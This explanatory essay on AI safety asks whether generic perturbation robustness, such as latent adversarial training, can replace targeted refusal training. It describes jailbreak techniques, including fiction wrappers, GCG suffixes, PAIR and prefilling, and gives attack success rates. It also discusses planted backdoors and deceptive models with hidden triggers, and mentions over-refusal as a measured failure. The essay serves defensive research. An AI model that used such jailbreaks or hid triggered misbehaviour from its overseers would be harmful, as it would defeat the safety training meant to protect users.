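# Can Generic Perturbation Robustness Replace Training Against Specific Harmful Behaviours?

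## What would it mean to make a model safe without naming the harm?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict enormous quantities of existing text, after which it can continue almost any text, including instructions for weapons. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which shifts the network's weights until the model answers questions helpfully and declines some of them.

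Fine-tuning for safety can be targeted or generic. In targeted training, developers use examples of a specific harmful behaviour to teach the model not to produce it. The most familiar form is refusal training, in which the model is shown harmful requests and learns to decline them. In generic robustness training, developers apply perturbations and train the model to keep its behaviour stable despite them, without specifying a harm to resist. A perturbation is a change to the model's input or internal state, made to see whether its output stays the same. Generic training is appealing because developers don't have to predict what will go wrong, but it is unclear whether it can replace targeted training.

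*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example of the problem both kinds address. A model refuses to help a user build a bomb, but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building bombs. The plain request is the clean prompt, and the same request with added text that should not change the answer is the wrapped prompt. A jailbreak is a wrapping that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Other jailbreaks use role-play, ciphers, ASCII art, rarely used languages or strings of gibberish found by automated search. Irpan and colleagues put sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, in the same family, because there too irrelevant text changes an answer the model would otherwise get right.

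The usual measure of weakness to jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. When Irpan and colleagues applied jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 67.8% before any extra training. Such figures depend on the judge that decides whether an attack has worked, which is often another language model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their judge by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes it recorded may have been false positives.

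A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Irpan and colleagues used 191 prompts of this sort, and warn that these prompts do not represent what users normally ask.

### Too many inputs to check

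A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts, and developers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Red teams, who attack a model to find its faults, search where they expect trouble. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) describes the remaining gap between the failures that developers identify and the ones they do not foresee. For example, when Gray Swan AI released Cygnet, which Casper rated as state of the art for robustness, red teamers took about a day to get instructions for Molotov cocktails out of it with very simple prompts.

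The standard way to fix a model's failures is adversarial training, in which an attacker alters inputs to make the model fail and developers train the model on those inputs. Developers generally need an example of a failure to fix it this way. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) collect cases where the fix did not extend beyond the training examples. Ziegler and co-workers trained text classifiers this way in 2022 and found them still somewhat vulnerable to the same method that had generated the training attacks. In 2024 a team at Anthropic planted a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) in a language model and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

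One explanation is that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities instead of removing them, and Sheshadri and colleagues review evidence for this. If the model still contains the bomb instructions, each new way of wrapping the request is another chance to get them, and a training set of known wrappings will always be out of date.

The alternative is to work on the model's internal computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model used in many of these experiments). At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called latent states or activations. Broadly, the early layers represent simple features such as grammar, and the later ones represent more abstract concepts. Anyone running the model on their own machine can read these numbers and overwrite them partway through the computation, which a user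 typing a prompt cannot do.

### From worst-case guarantees to disturbed latent states

The idea of overwriting a model's internal activations for safety came from a worry about deception. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) adopts a requirement from Paul Christiano's post on worst-case guarantees, published the same year, that a model should always behave "acceptably". This is a lower bar than behaving well, since a model can make honest mistakes or achieve nothing and still meet it. Christiano proposed training an adversary to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and penalising the model for that behaviour.

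Some inputs, however, are too hard for any adversary to find. Christiano's example was a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors were unknown when Hubinger wrote. The model could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but nobody could find the right pair. It would pass every test and then fail some time after a mathematician published the factors. A date would be a cruder trigger of the same sort.

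Christiano addressed this by relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave there. Some descriptions have to be ruled out, because any model would fail on "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger replaced that prohibition with a penalty equal to the chance that the described situation arises in deployment multiplied by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If there is a 1% chance that the factors turn up and a 90% chance of misbehaviour when they do, the penalty is 0.009. A situation too contrived ever to arise therefore adds almost no penalty.

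The overseer still has to estimate how the model would act on an input that nobody can show the model. For this, the scheme relies on transparency, meaning tools for reading a model's internals well enough to spot conditional misbehaviour without triggering it. Hubinger says the scheme has little chance without such tools.

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes a procedure concrete enough to implement. The model in training is the Agent, and a second program, the Surgeon, acts as its adversary. While the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's latent states that raises the loss, the number that measures how bad the output is. Training then updates the Agent to do better with that change in place, and the cycle repeats. The Surgeon's search can be simple. It might follow the gradient, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each activation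 would raise the loss, or it might try random changes and keep the ones that raise it.

The Surgeon can make the RSA-2048 model misbehave without factoring the number. Jermyn suspected that an early form of deception would look like a detector for being in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. The Surgeon only has to find that switch and flip it. The bad behaviour then appears on a harmless input during training, where the loss can correct it, and nobody needs to know the real trigger.

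If the Surgeon can change activations without limit, it can make any model fail. For example, if the model is meant never to write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards that word until the model writes it. Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer, and cap the size of each change. Jermyn also thought the method had to start early, because it could not fix a model that had already become robustly deceptive.

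In the comments, readers challenged the central assumption. One asserted that changing the inner state selectively is no easier than searching for bad inputs. Another explained how this might be true for RSA-2048. Suppose a single activation records whether the factors have appeared, and it must grow very large before the model misbehaves. A Surgeon restricted to small changes cannot push it that far directly. It has to find many small changes earlier in the model that add up to the same effect, which may be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Someone else asked why training would not teach the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon could no longer find the activation to change, and Jermyn agreed that training would create pressure to do this.

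The objection seems partly right. Casper and colleagues point out one solid advantage of searching latent states. Activations vary continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient through them directly, which is not possible with discrete text tokens. But a gradient helps only if the loss starts to rise as soon as the attacker moves the activations in the right direction. If a hidden behaviour leaves the loss unchanged until it switches on, the attacker has no gradient to follow. Only experiments can settle which of these describes a real model's hidden behaviour.

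Casper and colleagues, who credit all three posts, ran such experiments in 2024 using latent adversarial training (LAT), a form of adversarial training in which the attacker alters latent states instead of inputs. Computer vision researchers had used LAT since at least 2018 to defend image classifiers against conventional attacks. Casper and colleagues' new contribution was to use it against failures that developers had not identified. They used untargeted LAT, in which the attacker only pushes the model away from the desired output. It weakened some planted backdoors but entrenched others in certain configurations.

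The perturbation stands in for any difference between development and deployment that the developers failed to foresee. Nobody in this work expects a real attacker to manipulate the model's internals. Casper compares the approach to construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum load. The comparison makes the method look a little more reliable than it is. A floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one, but the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret, as Casper and colleagues admit, and a model that withstands a large one may still fail on a clever prompt. The simulated attacker used in training can also create latent states that no prompt would ever produce. This lets training expose failures for which no tester has found an input, but it also means that some of the training goes into resisting states that will never occur.

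### Where knowledge of the harm gets in

In untargeted LAT, the attacker uses no knowledge of any harm, but the rest of the training often uses some.

People can build knowledge of a harm into a method by picking prompts that touch on it, by telling the simulated attacker which bad output to bring about, or by judging which answer is safe and training the model to give it.

| Method | Harm knowledge in the prompts? | In the attacker's goal? | In the answer taught? |
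|---|---|---|---|
| Random latent noise | Not necessarily | No attacker | Yes, if people selected harmless replies |
| Untargeted LAT | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if people selected harmless replies |
| Consistency training | Yes, in the requests and wrappers | No attacker inside the training loop | Indirectly, through filtering |
| Targeted LAT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal training | Yes | No attacker | Yes |

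Casper and colleagues used random latent noise as a control, with perturbations the same size as the attacker's but not chosen to cause damage. In their experiments on image classifiers, neither random noise nor untargeted LAT required information about any harm, because the training labels only recorded what was in each picture. In their chat experiments, however, the model trained on 10,000 replies that people had preferred or that carried the label "harmless". The repair stage contained no harmful examples, but somebody had already sorted the good replies from the bad. The method was therefore not label-free, because label-free training uses no examples that an outside source has marked as correct or harmful outputs.

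Consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to related versions of a prompt, using its own outputs or latent states as the target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to supervising a new behaviour. In the paper's formal scheme, changing the perturbation changes the threat model, so whoever writes the perturbations in effect specifies what the model should resist. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from a standard collection of harmful instructions, wrapped them in several known kinds of jailbreak, and kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. Without that filter, the model's own bad answers can become the target, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) argues that the training may then reinforce them.

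Targeted LAT draws on all three sources. Sheshadri and colleagues typically give it a prompt, a harmless completion and a harmful one. The attacker perturbs the model's latent states to elicit the harmful completion, while training teaches the model to give the harmless one anyway. Their version of refusal training uses the same pairs of completions, with one loss term that moves the model toward the refusal and another that moves it away from the harmful reply. In their jailbreak experiments, adding targeted LAT to refusal training therefore requires no new information about the harm, because the attacker uses completions the developers already had.

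### Two senses of "substitute"

Generic training could replace targeted training entirely, or it could reduce how much targeted training a developer needs. In the first case, the developer would collect no harmful requests or refusals and give the attacker no harmful goal, but the model would still refuse the bomb request in both its plain and fictional forms. In the second, the developer would need a few hundred example requests instead of many thousands, or a handful of jailbreak types instead of a catalogue that someone has to keep updating.

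Whether generic training can replace targeted training and whether it can reduce the amount needed are separate questions that require different evidence. To test replacement, a researcher would train one copy of a model generically and another against the named harm, then compare their attack success rates at the same level of over-refusal. To test reduction, the researcher would shrink the targeted training set step by step, with and without generic training, and see how small it can get before attacks start to work again.

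Full replacement also faces a problem that no better attacker would solve, because training for stability keeps a model doing what it already does. A model that has learned only to predict text may well answer the bomb request, and a perfectly stable version of it would answer however the request was presented. Irpan and colleagues accept this limit for consistency training, which they say strengthens existing good behaviour without teaching any new good behaviour. Untargeted LAT can teach new behaviour because it trains on chosen answers, but if those answers are refusals, they already specify the harm.

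The models in these experiments usually behave safely before the experiment begins. Llama-2-7B-chat complied with none of Sheshadri and colleagues' direct harmful requests before they trained it, because its developers had already fine-tuned it for safety. If generic training makes such a model harder to jailbreak, the result supports at most the claim that generic training can reduce the need for targeted training. A test of whether it can replace targeted training would have to start from a model that had never had any.

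## How does training under untargeted perturbations work, and what has it fixed?

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the loss small on a set of examples. Each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and the loss L measures how badly the model's output misses y. A model can have a small loss on all of these examples and still fail on inputs very close to them. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small to see.

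Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the formulation later used in latent adversarial training. A developer first chooses which perturbations to allow, such as all those that change each pixel by at most a small amount. Training then minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. In the inner problem, an attacker searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss at the current weights. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

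### Attacking a latent state

LAT keeps both problems but moves the perturbation from the input to a layer inside the model. Cut the network at that layer. Everything before the cut is a feature extractor f, which turns the input x into a latent state f(x). Everything after it is a head g, which turns the latent state into an output. Left alone, the model computes g(f(x)). The attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the latent state, so the head receives f(x) + δ instead. Casper and colleagues train the model to solve

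min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ )

Here θ is all the weights in f and g, i indexes the examples, and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε limits the size of each perturbation to at most ε. The attack is untargeted, so it doesn't matter which output becomes more likely in place of yᵢ.

No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network, so the attacker searches for it with projected gradient descent. Suppose the latent state has only two numbers and δ may have length at most 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases. If the gradient is (3, 4), the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a step of length 0.7 gives δ = (0.42, 0.56). At this new point the gradient might be (4, 3), and another step of 0.7 takes δ to (0.98, 0.98). That δ has a length of about 1.39, so the projection step shrinks it back to length 1, at about (0.71, 0.71). After a fixed number of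 such steps, the developer holds δ fixed and makes an ordinary training update with it applied, then runs a new search for the next batch of examples.

If the loss stays small under every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can succeed. Mądry and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it depends on the search finding a perturbation close to the worst case. To check, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

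Even a perfect search would protect only against perturbations within the bound. A jailbreak adds or replaces words, which may move the latent states much further than ε from those of the clean prompt. The method therefore gives no mathematical guarantee against jailbreaks, and any protection has to be tested experimentally.

### Choosing the bound and the layer

A developer can't judge whether a change to a latent state is fair by looking at it, as they could with an image. Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, which makes the attack less likely to push them into a region the model never uses. They also scaled the perturbation so that activations that normally vary a lot could move further, but this made no clear difference.

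Later papers have used LAT with quite different settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight search steps and a bound of 2.0 at four layers spread through the model, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps and a bound of 6.0. These bounds can't be compared directly, because the scale of activations differs between models and between layers. Both papers use targeted attackers, but untargeted training involves the same problem of choosing a bound.

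The choice of layer matters a great deal, and Casper and colleagues made it by trial and error. In their image classifier, they attacked the activations from the last convolutional block, which is close to the output. In their language models, they got the best results from early layers (layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat). The language model results don't fit very well with the idea that LAT works by reaching abstract concepts, since language models tend to represent those in later layers.

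The method for picking the layer is also a problem. For the text classifier, the researchers compared layers partly by accuracy on the same human-written attacks they used as the unseen test. The model never trained on those attacks, but its results on them helped show which layer worked. A developer facing a truly unforeseen failure would have no such results.

### Why random noise is a weaker teacher

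The simplest alternative is to skip the search and add random noise, which developers already do for other reasons. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes two examples. Dropout switches off randomly chosen activations during training, and NEFTune adds noise to a language model's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer) so that the model follows instructions better.

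Random noise takes little compute because it needs no gradient search, but it is an inefficient way to raise the loss. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss depends only on the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient. An attacker can align the whole perturbation with the gradient, while a random vector in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. The latent state of one token in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so random noise of the same size as the attacker's perturbation typically changes the loss by about 1/64 as much, and half the time it lowers the loss.

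*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) compared the effects of random noise and gradient-based perturbations on the layers of an image classifier. A straight line could still separate two kinds of picture even under intense random noise, but the classifier could no longer tell them apart under gradient-based perturbations of the same intensity. The paper's method also avoided most of the computation of a search by reusing the gradients from the previous batch of images.

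Training with random noise can still help if the test also uses random noise. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, collected cases in which latent noise had turned a model's safe answer into an unsafe one. They then trained models to give the original safe answer with noise added to the layers where this had happened. After only 20 training steps, the average rate of unsafe answers under such noise fell in all six models tested, by 7 to 35 percentage points. But the training noise and the test noise were the same kind, so the result doesn't show protection against other attacks. The method also relies on knowledge about harm, because its training cases came from harmful prompts and a judge model had sorted the safe answers from the unsafe ones.

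### Perturbation training without labels

Untargeted LAT needs a desired output y for every example, because the attacker tries to push the model away from y. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for classifiers that removes this need by using the model's own current prediction in place of y. The attacker looks for the small change r to the input x that alters the prediction most, and training penalises the divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) between the predictions for x and x + r.

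This makes the search slightly harder, because with no perturbation the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. The method therefore takes a tiny random step first and computes the gradient from that point. Repeating this turns the random direction towards the one in which the prediction is most sensitive, which approximates the dominant eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, found that one repetition was enough.

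They also ran the same training with random perturbations instead of the search. The table gives the percentage of test images each version got wrong. In the rows with few labels, the models also trained on many unlabelled images.

| Images | Labelled examples | Error with random perturbations | Error with virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
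| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

Searching for the perturbation worked better than choosing it at random in every case. Miyato and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because a random direction changes from one training step to the next. They also point out that random training is meant to smooth the model in all directions at once, while virtual adversarial training concentrates on the most sensitive one.

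The MNIST results are encouraging evidence that generic training can reduce the need for targeted examples. With 100 labels, the error was only about twice what the same method achieved with 60,000. The model learned which digit was which from a few labels, and the stability penalty extended those labels to similar unlabelled images. This works when examples that should get the same answer lie close together. Handwritten sevens do, but it's much less clear that a plain request for bomb instructions lies close to the same request in cipher.

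In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of penalty when fine-tuning language models. They perturbed the input embeddings and minimised the ordinary loss on labelled examples plus a penalty for any resulting change in the prediction. They also used a second technique that keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much. With BERT, an early language model, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on the RTE dataset. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, where BERT already scored 92.9%, accuracy rose only to 93.0%.

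The aim of SMART was higher accuracy on ordinary tasks, and its penalty is label-free but the full training objective isn't.

### What latent adversarial training repaired

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three models by fine-tuning them on poisoned data. They then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning each model again on clean data without triggers, comparing LAT with conventional adversarial training and random latent noise.

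Robustness often reduces accuracy on normal inputs, so the researchers ran each method with several perturbation bounds and saved the model at several points in training. They plotted each saved model's performance on clean data against its performance under attack, and drew a curve through the models with the best trade-offs. A larger area under this curve means that a developer has better trade-offs to choose from.

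LAT's clearest win was in the image experiment. The researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight backdoors. Four responded to a 64-by-64-pixel patch pasted onto the picture, and four to a natural feature that some pictures already contained. Each trigger made the model give a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. After the repair stage, they tested the model on the backdoors and on 18 types of attack it had not trained on.

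LAT improved the area under the curve by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did, both for the held-out attacks and for the patch backdoors. If adversarial training enlarged the area by 1 unit, LAT enlarged it by 1.68. For natural-feature backdoors, LAT's improvement was only 1.5% larger. That is disappointing, because a trigger that resembles ordinary content is harder for developers to notice than a pasted square.

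The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, labelled passages by whether they described somebody being injured. The backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the poisoned data. For example, a sentence about a badly hurt person was labelled "non-injurious". The held-out attacks were passages that people had written to fool such a classifier. LAT's advantage over adversarial training was 1.1% for the held-out attacks and 1.0% for the backdoors, and it came mostly from models that balanced clean and robust performance evenly.

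One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the two methods were much more alike in the text experiments than in the image experiments. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't use gradients to adjust them directly, and the conventional method perturbed their embeddings instead. Casper and colleagues note that embeddings can count as the network's first latent state. Moving the attack from the embeddings to layer 3 is a much smaller change than moving it from pixels to the end of an image classifier.

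The researchers first fine-tuned the chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable replies, to imitate a model that has learned from bad text on the web. They also planted eight keywords that each triggered a string of nonsense. In the repair stage, they used 10,000 desirable replies. They ran the whole experiment twice, with a different dataset of replies each time, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the undesirable replies and the nonsense.

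On BeaverTails, which labels replies as harmful or harmless, LAT did better than embedding-space training at making the model forget harmful text. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, no method did this well, because the two kinds of reply were so similar that forgetting one meant forgetting the other. LAT removed backdoors better than embedding-space training with the Anthropic data, but worse with BeaverTails. The planted keywords and nonsense strings were the same in both runs, so changing the clean data was enough to reverse the ranking.

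### Where the training backfired

In the image experiment, conventional adversarial training often made the model weaker against attacks it had not trained on. In most runs, most of the saved models did worse on these held-out attacks than the original model had before training. A developer who tested only with the attacks used in training would have seen robustness improve and missed this loss. The harm isn't inevitable, since earlier work had found that the same kind of training could improve robustness to the held-out attacks, and it did so in some of Casper and colleagues' runs.

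The chat model showed a more serious problem. With some settings and stopping points, fine-tuning on clean data made the model more likely to produce the nonsense after a planted backdoor's keyword. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random latent noise. Random noise involves no search, so the attacker's choice of perturbation can't be the whole explanation.

Casper and colleagues could detect the entrenchment because they had planted the backdoors and knew every trigger. Someone using LAT against an unknown backdoor could measure only performance on clean data and known attacks, which would not show whether the backdoor was fading or growing stronger. This weakens the case for LAT as a defence against unforeseen failures, because the method needs careful tuning, and good tuning seems to require some knowledge of the failure. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable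 and harder to configure than conventional adversarial training.

All of these repair runs relied on examples of desirable behaviour. Casper and colleagues did not test whether users could jailbreak the chat model into giving harmful answers, and measured only the probability it assigned to fixed texts. They showed that LAT can remove some planted faults without using their triggers and can improve resistance to some unfamiliar attacks, though the evidence is much stronger for images than for language.

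### What later work has added

One line of work tries to give the perturbation a clearer meaning. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, wanted models to answer equally well however a user phrases a request. With Llama-2-13b-chat, the best answer across different wordings of a request could score twice as high as the worst. Wordings that produced poor answers also tended to lie further from the original in latent space, though the correlation was only 0.36.

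An ordinary LAT attacker might change the meaning of the request, so Fu and Barez instead had the attacker make the perturbation as large as possible while keeping the loss on the desired answer close to its original value. They did this because a true paraphrase shouldn't make a good answer much less likely. The developer now limits the change in loss, which is easier to interpret than an arbitrary distance. When a judge model compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's, their win rate on the wording they handled worst was only 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

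Another group of methods prepares a model for changes to its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that such fine-tuning shifts the model's latent states, and they trained the model in advance to behave safely despite such shifts. Their method makes one pass through the model to find the direction at each layer in which the loss on safety examples rises fastest, then trains with a perturbation of fixed size in that direction.

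Storing a perturbation for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) proposes perturbing only selected layers. The word "targeted" in its title refers to those layers, not to a targeted attacker. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine with training against a simulated harmful update to the weights. Vaccine's perturbations aren't aimed at a harmful output, but its training examples concern safety, and the simulated update requires still more knowledge of the harm.

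In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that searching for a single perturbation tends to expose a single kind of failure, while real jailbreaks produce many, such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and code. Their attacker therefore learns several perturbations at once in an early layer and measures how each one shifts the latent states in a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. It maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is large when they are big and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

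The attacker in this method needs neither a harmful answer to aim for nor information about what a refusal looks like. But the rest of the training does target harmful behaviour, because the model learns to refuse harmful requests under every perturbation while keeping its original answers to harmless ones. Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks, but that gain can't count as evidence for replacing targeted training because the method itself trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

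*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further in removing harmful content from the training data by applying LAT to abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviours. It reports robustness comparable to earlier LAT with about a thousandth of the training examples. According to the paper, earlier methods need more than 150,000 examples, although Casper and colleagues used only 10,000 in the repair stage for their chat model. Developers who train on traits don't have to list harmful requests, but they still have to decide which traits make a model safe.

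## How does training against a named harm work, and how far does it carry over?

Targeted training starts from a list of harmful requests, which generic training tries to do without. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Mistral-7B examples from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful requests, and had it write more, then kept one request from each cluster of similar ones. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model trained to answer requests helpfully, wrote a harmful answer to each request, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote a refusal. Each training example therefore consists of a request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer h.

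### Refusal training and its losses

The version of refusal training in these experiments minimises

−log P(y | x) − log(1 − P(h | x))

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model answers request x with y. The left-hand term is the "toward" loss, which is small when the refusal is likely. The right-hand term is the "away" loss, which is small when the harmful answer is unlikely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.8. The toward loss is then 2.30 and the away loss 1.61. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to about 0.11 and 0.05.

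A model could make both terms small by refusing everything, so developers add a third term computed on harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to give the helpful answers in the dataset. For Llama-3-8B, they kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the model in training when its predictions diverged from the copy's. Matching the frozen copy generally worked better, which they suspect is because the dataset's answers may be worse than those the model could already write.

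Plain refusal training has no attacker. The model is trained on undisguised requests, with no examples hidden in a cipher or role-play. R2D2, embedding-space training and targeted LAT all keep the refusal-training losses and add an attacker.

### Training on attack text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), along with a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences. R2D2 uses an automated attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping those tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is".

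A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step, it draws eight, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the model with the toward, away and usefulness losses. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

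GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat. The gains were smaller against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a developer may need to train against several kinds of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found another weakness in the R2D2 model. The harmful requests in the standard datasets are mostly commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the model seems to have learned to refuse requests because they are phrased that way. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Common tests of usefulness could miss this because researchers ran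 them without chat formatting but used it in the safety tests.

### Disturbing word vectors and latent states

Xhonneux and colleagues moved the attack from the text to the embeddings. Their attacker takes ten gradient steps to find a small shift in each token's embedding that makes the harmful answer more likely. Each shift is limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The model then learns to refuse with those shifts in place. This took about 299 times less computation than R2D2.

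A shifted embedding need not match any real word, so it isn't obvious that this training should help against text attacks. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 and 10% after embedding-space training. But PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after embedding-space training. A variant that borrows its loss from preference training stopped every attack tried on Phi-3-Mini. These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

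Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma, with the attacker switched off did not make it more robust, so the benefit came from the perturbations and not just from training on more refusals.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified language model, in which a theoretical bound on the damage from text attacks falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a hybrid method that adds some real text attacks to embedding-space training and has a similar running time.

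Targeted LAT applies the same idea deeper in the network. As before, f computes the latent state at the attacked layer and g does the rest. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that minimises

L_attack = −log P(h | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(y | g(f(x) + δ)))

This is the refusal-training loss with the refusal and the harmful answer swapped. Given the bomb request, the attacker searches for a change to the latent state that makes the model start giving instructions, even though the prompt contains no jailbreak. The developer then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to minimise

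L_model = L_defence + L_benign

L_defence = −log P(y | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(h | g(f(x) + δ)))

The developer always computes L_benign, the usefulness term, without any perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They perturbed only the latent states at the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the model train on different answers.

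### How the methods compared on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the trained models with plain harmful requests and five attacks: PAIR, GCG, AutoPrompt (which, like GCG, searches for effective strings), prefilling (in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer), and GCG combined with a long prompt full of examples of compliance. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

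| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding-space training and targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training helped in every test except PAIR, where it made the model easier to break. Sheshadri and colleagues don't explain why. The model may have become better at refusing requests that looked like its training data and worse at judging fluent rewrites, which would fit the grammar problem in R2D2. Adding the two attackers made the model harder to break with PAIR than it had been before refusal training.

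The stronger training lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 63.9% after refusal training to 61.3%. But the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so its robustness did not come from refusing everything.

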